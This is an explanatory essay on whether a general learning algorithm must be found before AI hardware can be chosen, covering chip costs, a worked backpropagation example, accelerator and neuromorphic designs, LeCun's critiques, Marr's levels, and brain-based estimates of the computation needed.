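# Must a general learning algorithm be found before the right AI hardware can be chosen?

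## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Most AI systems now in use acquire their abilities through a learning algorithm, a procedure that gradually adjusts the system in response to data. Computers carry out this procedure, usually with chips that do many simple calculations at once. Some researchers hope for a general learning algorithm, a single one that, without being redesigned for each task, could learn most of what a person can. They disagree about whether anyone can choose the right hardware for this algorithm before it is found, which matters for how laboratories spend their money.

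Suppose a laboratory can afford either to develop a new kind of chip or to look for better ways of learning on the chips it can already buy. A mistaken idea about learning can waste as little as a few weeks of computer time, while a mistake about the chip is slow and expensive. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) puts the typical cost of a next-generation chip at $30–80 million and the development time at two to three years, and says that hardware makes economic sense only if it is used for more than three years. A laboratory that starts on a chip today is therefore betting on what learning algorithms will look like five or six years from now.

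Some companies are betting on new hardware and others on a way of learning. Unconventional AI, a start-up under the chip designer Naveen Rao, raised $475 million in December 2025 to develop chips 1,000 times more energy-efficient than current ones. According to Reuters' *Unconventional AI buys Israeli chip startup NeuReality to speed product development*, the company expected to need three years for research and five to develop a product, though it already has a first test chip. David Silver, the architect of the Go-playing program AlphaGo, founded the London laboratory Ineffable Intelligence to work on reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. Engineers from NVIDIA, an established chip maker, are designing the infrastructure together with his. Each company also does some work on the other side of the question. Silver's laboratory has a say in the hardware, and Unconventional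 AI builds models as well as chips. Deutscher (2026) reported the first of these models in June, in *Unconventional AI debuts oscillator-based Un-0 model series*.

### Three questions that the debate runs together

When people argue about which bet is wiser, they are often answering different questions.

One question is whether anyone can choose the hardware before knowing the algorithm. Google's newest AI chips show how closely designers can fit a chip to algorithms they already have. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* explains that the company sized the on-chip memory of one chip, the TPU 8i, for the intermediate results that a language model stores while it produces an answer. It based the bandwidth of the network between chips on the needs of training models with a trillion adjustable numbers. Google could not have worked out these requirements before the algorithms existed. But a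 designer who doesn't yet know the algorithm can aim at a broad family of algorithms and accept a looser fit. Hooker points out that the risk of doing so depends on how much one expects future algorithms to differ from today's neural networks. Someone who expects similar algorithms with more data and computation will see little risk in ordering specialised chips.

The question also depends on adequacy, meaning whether existing machines are fast enough to run a good algorithm if somebody had one. This is hard to settle by measurement without the algorithm. People often compare machines with the brain instead. *80년 컴퓨팅의 규칙을 깨다…AI 컴퓨팅의 근본을 재설계하는 '언컨벤셔널 AI'* (최, 2026), a Korean profile of Unconventional AI, reports Rao's remark that people think on 20 watts while AI computing uses megawatts, which he finds embarrassing. The comparison is a good reason to believe that far more efficient learning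 is physically possible, but a weaker reason to believe that existing chips are too slow, since a machine can be fast enough and still cost too much to run.

The last question is whether the machine affects which algorithms people find or which ones can work at all. Even if every algorithm could run on every computer given enough time, researchers might try only the ones that run quickly on the machines they have. Rao makes the second, stronger claim. In his account, as 최 describes it, natural learning systems never calculated with numbers but exploited the physics of the material they are made of. The profile compares a GPU to a computer that calculates airflow from formulas, and the chip Rao wants to a wind tunnel, which simply blows the air.

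A person can answer yes to one of these questions and no to another. A researcher who thinks that a computer on sale today could learn as well as a human, given the right program, says yes on adequacy. She may still say no on order, because she can't tell what chip to manufacture for that program until she has seen it. Her colleague agrees that today's chips are fast enough, but suspects that everyone chooses methods that happen to run well on them, so the right program goes unwritten. The colleague says yes on both adequacy and dependence. A third person might think that today's methods are the right ones but need a thousand times more computation, and that any sufficiently fast machine would do. That person says no on both adequacy and dependence. Rao seems to say yes on order because he says yes on dependence. He expects the circuit to supply part of the learning, so he can commit to a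 kind of circuit early.

The colleague is a difficult case for the laboratory with one large project, because she thinks the existing chips are good enough but might still vote for the new one.

### A small network, and three things to keep apart

A neural network is a set of simple units with weighted connections between them, and a very small one is enough to show what the main terms mean. Say that the network estimates the price of a flat, in hundreds of thousands of dollars, from the number of bathrooms and bedrooms. Both numbers go to two intermediate units, A and B, and the outputs of A and B go to a final unit that gives the price:

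A = 0.5 × bathrooms + 0.25 × bedrooms

B = 1 × bathrooms − 0.25 × bedrooms

price = 1 × A + 2 × B

If the sum for A or B is negative, that unit outputs zero. The six multipliers are the weights. For a flat with one bathroom and two bedrooms, A is 1.0, B is 0.5 and the estimate is 2.0, or $200,000. The flat sold for $300,000, so the estimate is too low by 1.0, or $100,000.

Suppose the error is half the squared difference between the estimate and the true price, so here it is 0.5. Backpropagation is the standard way to compute how fast the error changes as each weight rises. This rate is the weight's gradient, and it helps decide which weights to change and by how much. The computation starts at the output and works back. As the estimate rises, the error changes at a rate equal to the estimate minus the true price, here −1. The weight between B and the price multiplies B's value of 0.5, so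 its gradient is −1 × 0.5 = −0.5. The weight between bedrooms and B is one step further back. B affects the estimate through a weight of 2, so the error changes at a rate of −1 × 2 = −2 as B rises. The weight between bedrooms and B multiplies the number of bedrooms, which is 2, so its gradient is −2 × 2 = −4.

Gradient descent then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. With a step size of 0.02, the new weight is the old weight minus 0.02 times the gradient:

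| Connection | Old weight | Gradient | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathrooms to A | 0.50 | −1 | 0.52 |
| Bedrooms to A | 0.25 | −2 | 0.29 |
| Bathrooms to B | 1.00 | −2 | 1.04 |
| Bedrooms to B | −0.25 | −4 | −0.17 |
| A to price | 1.00 | −1 | 1.02 |
| B to price | 2.00 | −0.5 | 2.01 |

With the new weights, the estimate for the same flat is about $253,000. Repeating this process over many thousands of flats makes the network a usable estimator. The large models behind today's chatbots learn in essentially the same way, but with billions of weights instead of six.

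The learning algorithm is the procedure that changes the system in response to data. Here, it uses backpropagation to find the gradients and gradient descent to update the network with them. The network design is the layout of two inputs, two intermediate units and one output, along with the rule that turns negative sums into zero. The hardware architecture consists of the computer's processing units, its memory and the connections between them. AI researchers also call a network's layout its "architecture", but from here on the word refers only to hardware.

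In this example, the network design, the learning algorithm and the hardware can each be changed without changing the other two. Adding a third intermediate unit gives a new design that can be trained with the same learning algorithm. The original design could also be trained without backpropagation, by nudging the weights at random and keeping the nudges that reduce the error, though this algorithm is much worse. The table comes out the same on a phone, on a supercomputer or on paper. Hooker writes that machine learning researchers similarly tend to treat hardware, software and algorithm as three separate choices. She traces this habit to the decades when general-purpose chips improved so predictably that few people had reason to build anything else.

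The separation is less clear in a larger network. Computing A and B means multiplying a grid of weights by a list of inputs, which is called matrix multiplication. Between two layers of 10,000 units each, this takes 100 million multiplications. None of them depends on another, so a computer that can do many at once has a large advantage. Backpropagation also requires the computer to store the values of A and B until the backward pass needs them. To correct the weight between bedrooms and B, the computer has to fetch two numbers from elsewhere in the network, the error at the output and the weight of 2 between B and the output. Chips differ widely in how easily they do this, and some can hardly do it at all.

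### Four kinds of chip

A CPU, the main processor of an ordinary computer, can run any kind of software. It repeatedly loads values from memory, calculates, and stores the result back in memory. Google Cloud's *TPU architecture* lists flexibility as the CPU's greatest benefit and slow memory access as its limitation.

A GPU has thousands of arithmetic units that work on many numbers at the same time. Engineers developed GPUs for graphics, and researchers began using them for neural networks in the 2000s. Google Cloud estimates that a GPU does about ten times as much work as a CPU in the same time on a typical training job. But it is still a general-purpose processor, and its arithmetic units must read their inputs from nearby storage and write their results back for every calculation.

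A TPU is Google's own chip for neural networks. Its core is a grid of multipliers, 256 by 256 in recent versions, each wired directly to the next. The chip loads the weights into the grid and then streams the data through. Each multiplier passes its result to its neighbour, so the grid doesn't need to access memory until the matrix multiplication is finished. This design makes the TPU less flexible, and it can't run general-purpose software such as a word processor. GPUs and TPUs are both accelerators, a general name for chips that do many simple arithmetic operations at once, and they have become more alike. NVIDIA's current GPU, called Rubin, has 896 blocks dedicated to matrix multiplication, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference*.

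Neuromorphic chips are modeled on the brain. Intel's *Taking Neuromorphic Computing to the Next Level with Loihi 2* describes a chip with up to 128 cores, each with its own memory for up to 8,192 artificial neurons and their connections. The neurons communicate without a central clock, using brief signals called spikes that are sent only when there is information to pass on. Because Loihi 2 uses no separate memory chips, a bigger network needs more Loihi chips. Intel has combined 1,152 of them in one system, Hala Point, which supports 1.15 billion neurons and uses at most 2,600 watts. Learning on such a chip relies mostly on information available at the connection itself. This makes backpropagation a poor fit, and Intel claims that Loihi 2's on-chip learning supports approximations of it. Developers can also train a spiking network elsewhere by backpropagation and load the result onto the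 chip.

### One accelerator in figures

Arguments about whether machines are fast enough need a machine to refer to, and Rubin will serve. NVIDIA lists these figures for a single GPU:

| Property | One Rubin GPU |
|---|---|
| Peak speed with 16-bit numbers | 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
| Peak speed with 8-bit numbers | 17.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
| Peak speed with 4-bit numbers, in training | 35 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
| Memory | 288 GB |
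| Memory bandwidth | 19.2 TB/s |

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with fractional parts, and FLOP/s is the number done per second. The speeds given here are peaks, which real programs seldom reach. The chip's headline speed is higher, at 50 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but it applies only when the chip can skip over zeros in the data. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chip moves data between its memory and its processing units, and it limits speed separately from the arithmetic. At 19.2 terabytes per second, reading the full memory once takes 15 milliseconds. (Tom's Hardware reports 22 terabytes per second, as did an earlier NVIDIA specification marked as preliminary, but the lower figure is for the system now on sale.) Google's TPU7x is in the same class, with 2.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, 192 GiB of memory and 7.4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, according to Google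 Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*.

The table shows that Rubin works almost nine times faster on 4-bit numbers than on 16-bit ones, and few users outside AI would want arithmetic that coarse. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, observed in a keynote that deep learning can be effective with less precise calculations and that engineers were looking for new ways to represent numbers in circuits (Facebook AI, 2019). Researchers found that their algorithm could tolerate less precise arithmetic before engineers designed chips to exploit this. But that algorithm was already in wide use, so the example doesn't show what a designer should do for one that nobody has found.

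### Four views

The answers that people give fall into four main views:

- Nobody can know what hardware a general learning algorithm needs until somebody has found it, so the search for the algorithm should come first.
- Ordinary computers would already run a good algorithm fast enough, and the only thing missing is the algorithm.
- Learning cannot be separated from the machine that does it, so anyone who wants a better kind of learning has to develop the two together.
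- The hardware at hand decides which algorithms researchers find, and an idea can win what Hooker calls the hardware lottery by suiting the available machines without being better than its rivals.

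## The view that the algorithm must come first

The argument for finding the algorithm first has three premises:

- What a machine must do well depends on the algorithm it will run.
- Researchers can test a new algorithm at small scale on ordinary computers.
- A chip fixes its designers' choices years before anyone uses it.

If these claims are all true, anyone who designs a chip before the algorithm exists is making an expensive guess. Few people dispute the cost and lead time of chips, so the argument depends mostly on how closely a machine has to fit its algorithm and how much people can learn from a small test.

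### What a machine has to do well

From the 1950s to the 1980s, neural networks generally used units that were either on or off. Multiplication was very slow at the time, and with on-off inputs a machine could compute the weighted sums by addition alone. But backpropagation can't find useful gradients for such units, because a slight change in a weight either leaves their output the same or makes it jump. As LeCun explains in *Deep Learning Hardware* (2019), the smoothly varying units that backpropagation needs became practical only when workstations approached a million multiplications and additions per second. An engineer who built the ideal neural-network chip in 1975 might well have left out the multipliers, which would have made the chip nearly useless for backpropagation, the algorithm people wanted to run by the late 1980s.

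Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, says in The Next Platform's *Hardware Slaves to the Master Algorithm* that once a system has learned something, the result is a simple program that engineers can easily build into a chip. But nobody knows what the program will be until the system has seen the data, and the better learning algorithms are more flexible, which makes them harder to build into a chip. He also warns that a chip that is good for deep learning may be bad for whatever comes next. Still, he suggests that chip makers can already start with some basic operations that had hardly changed in five years.

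LeCun's own forecasts show how hard it is to know which operations those are. In *Deep Learning Hardware*, written for chip designers to accompany his keynote at the International Solid-State Circuits Conference, he expected most of the computation in future systems to be convolution, which applies the same small filter to every part of an image or other signal. He also thought that researchers would need chips that work well on one example at a time, and that this would end the reliance on matrix multiplication as the basic operation. Seven years later, most leading systems are language models that use the transformer, a different network design, and the newest GPUs and TPUs are still mainly matrix multipliers. He was right about other things, including much larger networks, coarser number formats and self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting hidden parts of its data.

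Few people knew the algorithms better than LeCun did, so his mistake about convolution is good evidence that designers can't foresee what future algorithms will need. But the engineers who kept making matrix multiplication faster didn't know the future algorithms either, and their chips turned out to suit those algorithms very well. A guess about a broad family of algorithms can succeed where a more specific guess would fail.

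### LeCun's experience with chips

LeCun's caution comes partly from having worked on such chips himself. In 1988 he joined a group at Bell Laboratories that spent a decade developing hardware for neural networks, and there he created the first convolutional network. The group then developed a chip called ANNA specifically to run networks of this kind. It could run one with 130,000 connections in about a millisecond, roughly 500 times faster than the best workstations of the time, and it recognised handwritten zip codes about as accurately. ANNA came close to commercial use for reading envelopes and bank checks, but software on ordinary signal-processing chips eventually took its place. LeCun writes that reprogrammable chips matched its speed only two years later. (The papers he cites are from 1991 and 1992 for ANNA and from 1996 for its rival, so the gap may have been nearer four years.)

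He concludes that unusual chips are hard to bring to market and that whole-system performance matters more than raw speed. This is a good argument against exotic hardware but not quite one for finding the algorithm first, because ANNA's designers already had a good algorithm. Their chip still lost because general-purpose processors kept improving.

Other early chips fit the argument better. LeCun says they failed partly because they were inflexible or because their designers had built them for kinds of neural network with "no proven practical use". One general lesson he draws from the field's history is that "specialized hardware does not enable new methods". GPUs did help to revive neural networks, but he says this was because they were widely available, programmable and well supplied with software.

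LeCun advises using different machines at different stages. Researchers who are still looking for a method need flexible machines with accurate arithmetic, because when an experiment fails they need to know that rounding errors weren't the cause. Once a method is well understood, a company can retrain its models on specialised chips with less precise arithmetic. His answer to whether deep learning needs its own hardware is "a resounding yes". According to VentureBeat (2019), he also told his audience of chip designers that better hardware leads to better algorithms, whose results persuade more people to build better hardware.

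### The dispute over brain-like chips

LeCun's best-known criticism is of spiking chips. In August 2014 IBM presented TrueNorth, a neuromorphic chip with a million artificial neurons. LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, emailed journalists that its performance was "not what it seems". In the New York Times article *A New Computer Chip Functions Like a Brain, IBM Says*, Markoff (2014) reported LeCun's complaint that IBM had tested the chip inadequately. The chip's task was to detect moving pedestrians and cars, which LeCun said would impress nobody in computer vision.

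Terrence Sejnowski, a computational neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, replied that TrueNorth was "like the first transistor". He said it would need many generations before it could compete, but would then bring neural networks to mobile phones, which GPUs would never do. Sejnowski is right that an early device can lose to a mature one and still be the better idea. But engineers knew what the first transistor was for, because vacuum tubes already amplified and switched signals, and they could judge each new transistor by how well it did the same job. TrueNorth's designers had no brain-like learning algorithm that already worked and needed only a cheaper component.

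Neuromorphic chip researchers at first had no agreement on what their chips would do beyond helping brain research, according to *Neuromorphic Chips Are Destined for Deep Learning—or Obscurity*, IEEE Spectrum's report on a 2017 workshop. Deep learning then emerged outside the field, and the groups began to run deep networks on their chips. Steve Furber, who leads the SpiNNaker neuromorphic project in Manchester, admitted at the workshop that nobody had yet shown a compelling mass-market use in which a neuromorphic system beat the alternatives.

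By 2019 LeCun was objecting more precisely that no learning algorithm for spiking networks had come close to the accuracy of backpropagation with ordinary units. Hunsberger and Eliasmith (2016), in *Training Spiking Deep Networks for Neuromorphic Hardware*, had made some progress by softening the response of the artificial neurons so that they could train a deep network in the usual way, and then converting it into a spiking one. The method gave the best results for spiking networks of that type on five test datasets, including the large ImageNet collection of photographs. But the spikes contributed nothing to the learning, which is consistent with LeCun's complaint that learning algorithms didn't exploit what is special about spiking networks.

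Mike Davies, the head of Intel's neuromorphic research, answered LeCun at the same 2019 conference. He argued that deep learning is a procedure for optimising a network and shouldn't be called learning. If the goal is a machine that keeps learning from its surroundings as an animal does, accuracy on a fixed set of photographs is a poor measure of progress. This seems to me a fair point about the benchmark, but there still needs to be some other test on which spiking systems do better.

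LeCun has held algorithms that run in software to the same standard. In answers to readers' questions collected by FastML, he said that Hierarchical Temporal Memory, a brain-inspired theory from the entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins, had come nowhere near the best results on any serious task. A blog post, *Machine Learning As a Fashion Industry* (2015), objects that LeCun himself worked on convolutional networks for two decades while they failed to beat any benchmark. This overstates the failure, since by the late 1990s a system his team had developed was reading between 10% and 20% of all bank checks in the United States. But most researchers did lose interest in neural networks for more than a decade, and under a strict rule about benchmarks LeCun would have had to give up too.

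LeCun also made this argument at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. According to a second-hand account, MfgRobots' *AI Pioneer Warns That Today's AI Hardware Focus Is Misguided*, he said an algorithm should be shown to work before anyone makes chips for it. His own career has since followed that order. Fortune (2025) reported that he was planning a company to develop world models, which are systems that learn how their surroundings work from video and other data. ECCV's *Yann LeCun* (2026) lists him as executive chairman of AMI Labs. ITPro's *Who is Yann LeCun?* reports his view that larger versions of today's systems won't be enough and that "we're missing something big" about how machines can learn efficiently. In TweakTown's *Meta's chief scientist*, he says of new hardware that AI "doesn't require it, but it would be nice".

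Some neuromorphic researchers have moved closer to his view. According to the summary of EE Times' podcast *Fixing AI's Bottlenecks* (2026), a panel of them discussed how the field once expected intelligence to emerge from scale alone and now puts more effort into designing and training algorithms.

### Spikes, numbers and analogue memory

William Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, has a more technical objection to spiking chips. Physics World's *Are neuromorphic systems the future of high-performance computing?* describes a debate in which he said that spikes are an inefficient way to represent numbers. To send a whole number from 0 to 255 between two units, an ordinary chip needs eight binary digits. A spiking chip that represents the number by a count of spikes needs up to 255 spikes, or about 128 on average if all the numbers are equally likely. Doubling the range adds one binary digit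 but doubles the number of spikes.

Ralph Etienne-Cummings of Johns Hopkins University, who argued the other side, pointed out that in a neural system the information is in the intervals between spikes. Two spikes are then enough to send any number, since the receiver can measure the time between them. But if the chip can distinguish 256 intervals, the longest lasts 255 time steps, whereas eight binary digits can carry the same number over a single wire in eight steps. The spiking chip sends fewer signals but can take longer, which can be a good trade when most units have nothing to send, because a silent unit uses little energy.

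How often units are silent depends on the algorithm. LeCun notes that neurons in the brain are on average at 2% of their maximum activity, and he can imagine future learning algorithms that also keep most units off. Chips that react only to signals, such as spiking chips, might then become worthwhile, but he would want to see such an algorithm first.

Dally only partly agrees with LeCun. In MIT Technology Review's *The next AI explosion will be defined by the chips we build* (2019), he predicts that the next big breakthrough in AI will come from hardware design rather than algorithms, since many of the algorithms in use date from the 1980s. He objects to a particular way of building chips, and his employer sells chips built in a competing way.

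LeCun's doubts about analogue chips, which represent numbers by physical quantities such as voltages, are also about engineering. A chip usually has to reuse the same circuits for many parts of a network in turn and store the results in between. As LeCun explained in eeNews Europe's *RISC-V boom from edge AI says Facebook's chief AI scientist*, an analogue chip needs either analogue memory, which isn't yet cheap and low-power enough, or converters to and from digital form, which "kills the entire idea". A better memory device could remove this obstacle without a new learning algorithm.

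### Marr's three levels

The idea that people can work on an algorithm separately from its machine has a well-known philosophical basis. In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can understand anything that processes information. The top level is what problem the system solves and why. The middle level is the algorithm and how it represents its inputs and outputs. The bottom level is the physical implementation.

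Marr thought that an algorithm is usually easier to understand from the problem it solves than from the hardware that runs it. He compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying flight through feathers alone. Another of his examples is a cash register, which has to add because addition is the right way to combine prices. One algorithm is to write the prices as decimal digits, add the last digits and carry any excess to the next column. A machine can do this with toothed wheels or transistors, and a child can do it on paper. Somebody who examined only the wheels would have trouble working out why they turn as they do.

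LeCun uses a similar comparison. In the slides for his inaugural lecture at the Collège de France, *Leçon Inaugurale au Collège de France* (Le Cun, 2016), he calls the brain an existence proof of intelligent machines, just as birds and bats were for heavier-than-air flight. But he advises engineers to take inspiration from it without copying it, as the French inventor Clément Ader copied the bat. (Ader's first machine did leave the ground in 1890, 13 years before the Wright brothers flew, so copying got him further than the comparison might suggest.)

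In Marr's terms, the designers of a spiking chip have to decide whether spikes belong to the brain's algorithm or only to its implementation. IEEE Spectrum reports that researchers don't know whether spiking is central to how the mind works or an accidental by-product. Bruno Olshausen, a neuroscientist at Berkeley, sees this uncertainty as a reason to build chips that do what neurons do and find out what they are good for. That is a reasonable way to study brains, but it doesn't always require new circuits. SpiNNaker produces its spikes in software on ordinary ARM processors, so its users can change how the neurons behave without manufacturing another chip.

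A common objection to Marr is that the levels constrain one another, which Marr himself accepted. He observed that connections are easy to add in a brain, where they can grow in three dimensions, and much harder to add on a flat chip, so an algorithm with many connections suits a brain better than a chip. In another example, researchers chose on-off units for early neural networks because multiplication required a lot of computation. Giacomo Indiveri, who directs the Institute of Neuroinformatics in Zurich, goes further. He told Physics World that the brain has "no distinction between an abstract algorithm and the computing substrate".

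Indiveri may be right about the brain without refuting Marr. A mechanical cash register doesn't store its algorithm separately from its wheels either, yet people can describe the algorithm and run it on something else. The view that the algorithm comes first requires only that the same be possible for learning. It would be hard to defend if some kind of learning worked only in a particular material and no ordinary computer could imitate it well enough to test it. The imitation must also be fast enough, because researchers will not try an algorithm that takes years to run.

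### When a small trial misleads

The premise about small tests is the weakest of the three, and the best evidence against it comes from LeCun's own field. The basic techniques of deep learning existed by the late 1980s, but a typical research workstation in the 1990s did only about 10 million FLOP/s, and training a simple convolutional network to read handwritten characters could take weeks. The GPUs researchers used around 2013 did about a trillion FLOP/s, 100,000 times as many. A training run that took a week on such a GPU would have taken the workstation about 1,900 years.

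In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, working in Geoffrey Hinton's laboratory in Toronto, used GPUs to train a large convolutional network on 1.3 million labelled photographs. It reduced the error rate in the ImageNet competition from 25% to 16%, and within two years almost everyone in computer vision had switched to such networks. No trial in 1995 could have shown this, and a researcher who relied on small tests would have had little reason to expect it. LeCun blames the long delay on slow machines and on a lack of large datasets and shared software.

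The small tests were still worth something. The early networks read zip codes and bank checks well, which showed that the algorithm could learn a useful task. What nobody could tell from them was how it would compare with its rivals on much harder problems. A success in a small trial is therefore more informative than a failure, and a researcher can learn more by running the trial at several sizes. In this invented example, each tenfold increase in computation cuts the error of method A by 20% and that of method B by 30%:

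| Computation | Error of method A | Error of method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 10.0% | 15.0% |
| 10 units | 8.0% | 10.5% |
| 100 units | 6.4% | 7.4% |
| 1,000 units | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| 10,000 units | 4.1% | 3.6% |

A laboratory with only 100 units will see method B lose every time, but it can see that B is catching up if it compares the rates of improvement. This comparison works only while the trend continues, and it fails for an algorithm that shows no benefit below a certain size.

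For an algorithm like that, the laboratory needs a faster machine to find out whether the idea is any good, but the machine doesn't necessarily have to be designed for the algorithm. Krizhevsky used low-cost GPUs. The test requires a special chip only if the algorithm runs so badly on every general-purpose machine that waiting for faster ones, or buying more of them, won't help.

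## The view that existing computers are already fast enough

If ordinary computers are good enough for testing a learning algorithm, they may also be good enough for running the finished version. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007), John McCarthy, the computer scientist who gave the field its name, gave his opinion that the computers of 30 years earlier were "fast enough if only we knew how to program them". He noted that some people thought AI needed much faster computers as well as new ideas.

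McCarthy argued against special machines on the ground that a computer can simulate any other machine. Many inventors had proposed machines that they hoped would be intelligent in ways that computer programs couldn't be, but they usually simulated the machine on a computer first and then began to doubt that it was worth building. Companies had spent many billions of dollars on making ordinary computers faster, so a new kind of machine had to be very fast to beat its own simulation. McCarthy also thought that speed was the only advantage of parallel machines, and that they were awkward to program.

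LeCun's ANNA chip, which lost its lead to ordinary processors within a few years, fits this argument. But the argument only compares new machines with existing ones, and both might be too slow. To show that existing machines are fast enough, McCarthy relied on the view that whenever a computer needs a lot of computation to do what a person does, its programmers don't understand how to do the task efficiently. His example was Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, which did many millions of times as much computation as he thought the game required. He expected that a better understanding of chess would lead to human-level programs that needed far less computation.

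Later chess programs give him some support. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes quotes Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, as saying that a brain much smaller than an insect's would be enough to play chess much better than a person. Byrnes roughly checked this by comparing a neural network that plays superhuman chess, which has fewer than 50 million weights, with a honey bee, which has perhaps a billion connections between its neurons. Chess may be unusually easy for machines, though, and Christiano thought that science makes better use of a human brain than chess does.

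The weakness of McCarthy's view is that no result could count against it. However much computation a program needs, he could reply that its programmers still have something to understand. He also didn't say that the missing idea was a learning algorithm. He expected a machine that learns like a child to work eventually, but he complained that nearly all learning systems had very limited ways of representing information. Someone could agree with him that existing computers are fast enough and still doubt that a general learning algorithm exists.

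### An estimate from the brain

The human brain offers a more independent check, because it can do everything that a person's mind can do. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) describes an investigation for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy into what computer speed would be enough, given the right software, to perform any mental task that people can. He consulted more than 30 experts. He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge you have seen is made of steel. You can work out how many bricks would do the same job as the steel, but a better design might need far fewer.

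His main method counts the signals between neurons. The brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, which are the connections between them. Carlsmith assumes that a neuron sends a spike between once every ten seconds and once a second, so between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes cross a synapse every second. A simple model of what each of these spikes does to the receiving neuron takes one FLOP. Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the real effect is more complicated:

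Lowest: 10¹³ spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 10¹³ FLOP/s

Highest: 10¹⁵ spikes per second × 100 FLOP = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

Carlsmith also allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for computing whether it fires, which gives the same range again for the whole brain. He thinks the computation for the changes involved in learning probably fits within that range too, partly because many of them are slow, but he is less sure about this.

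Another of Carlsmith's methods scales up from a task that computers can already do. The neural network EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10⁹ FLOP to classify a photograph, and people can recognise about ten images a second, so running the network at that speed takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith guesses that fully matching human performance would take 100 times more, and that the brain devotes between 0.01% and 0.1% of its capacity to the task. Scaling up to the whole brain then gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. He calls these guesses "very made-up", and a wider range of guesses gives 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A similar calculation, based on neural networks that predict the signals leaving the eye, gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

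Carlsmith also considers the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit of information. Given that minimum, an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could do only about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary FLOP/s. This isn't a strict limit on the brain, which may not work by operations of that kind. His last method compares how fast brains and computers move information. He gives two examples, which he hasn't checked. One suggests 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less, and the other suggests at least 10¹⁶.

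Carlsmith, who trained as a philosopher, concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that the task has less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹. One Rubin GPU, the example accelerator, has a peak speed four times the lower figure. But the range is wide, spanning a factor of a million, and Carlsmith warns that neuroscientists have reached no consensus.

### How much less than a brain would do

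Byrnes thinks much less would be enough. In January 2023 he gave a 75% probability that a single gaming PC of the time could run, at human speed, an AI as good at inventing new science as the mathematician John von Neumann. He assumed that researchers would already have known how to create such an AI for about three years and would have made it more efficient. The PC's graphics chip does 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Byrnes arrives at a similar requirement by using the lower estimates of the number of synapses and how often neurons fire, and by counting one FLOP for each spike that reaches a synapse.

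Byrnes thinks even this estimate is too high, because nobody who understood the brain's algorithm would run it by simulating neurons. He gives the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 game console that ran at about 3 megahertz. In 2011, a programmer who wanted to imitate it perfectly struggled to make his program keep up on a 3-gigahertz PC, which was a thousand times faster. But 25-megahertz PCs had played the same games in the 1990s with rougher imitations. Byrnes would therefore cut the brain estimate by a further factor of perhaps 100, though he admits that he doesn't justify the number. Justifying it would be hard, since the size of the reduction depends on an algorithm that nobody has found.

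Others disagree with Byrnes by large factors in both directions. The median of 108 forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 3,000 times his figure. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wouldn't be surprised if people eventually ran human-level AI on a home computer from 1995, but Byrnes knows of no written argument for this.

McCarthy's claim about the computers of 1977 is even more extreme. The Cray-1, one of the fastest computers of that year, had a peak speed of about 160 million FLOP/s, roughly one six-millionth of Carlsmith's best guess. McCarthy could still be right, because Carlsmith estimated a speed that would be enough, which may be higher than the minimum needed. But evidence from the brain supports only a weaker version of McCarthy's claim, in which computers became fast enough much more recently.

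### The computation in a lifetime of learning

A computer that can run a trained system may still be too slow to train it. People offer a comparison here too, because a person learns everything they know with one brain in a few decades. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so at Carlsmith's best guess:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

One Rubin GPU at peak speed would need about eight years for this, and 100 of them would need a month. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, the largest training run known in September 2026 was that of Grok 4, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI. It took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 times as much as the human lifetime. The comparison changes a great deal with the estimate for the brain:

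| Brain's computation | Rubin GPUs needed at peak speed | Computation in 10⁹ seconds | Compared with Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 1/400 | 10²² FLOP | 50,000 times less |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 1/4 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 500 times less |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 25 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 times less |
| 10²¹ FLOP/s | 250,000 | 10³⁰ FLOP | 2,000 times more |

The figures for training are also uncertain, since companies often don't publish them. Epoch AI sometimes has to infer the computation from a model's test scores. When it tried this on models with known figures, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is small compared with a factor of 500. Larger training runs may well have taken place in secret.

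Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, used the lifetime calculation in a 2020 draft report on when companies could afford to train an AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but she gave it a weight of only 5%. According to Epoch AI's summary of the report, she gave 65% to estimates based on how much data a neural network of the current kind would need if it did as much computation per second as the brain. The central figures for these estimates range from 10³² to 10³⁷ FLOP.

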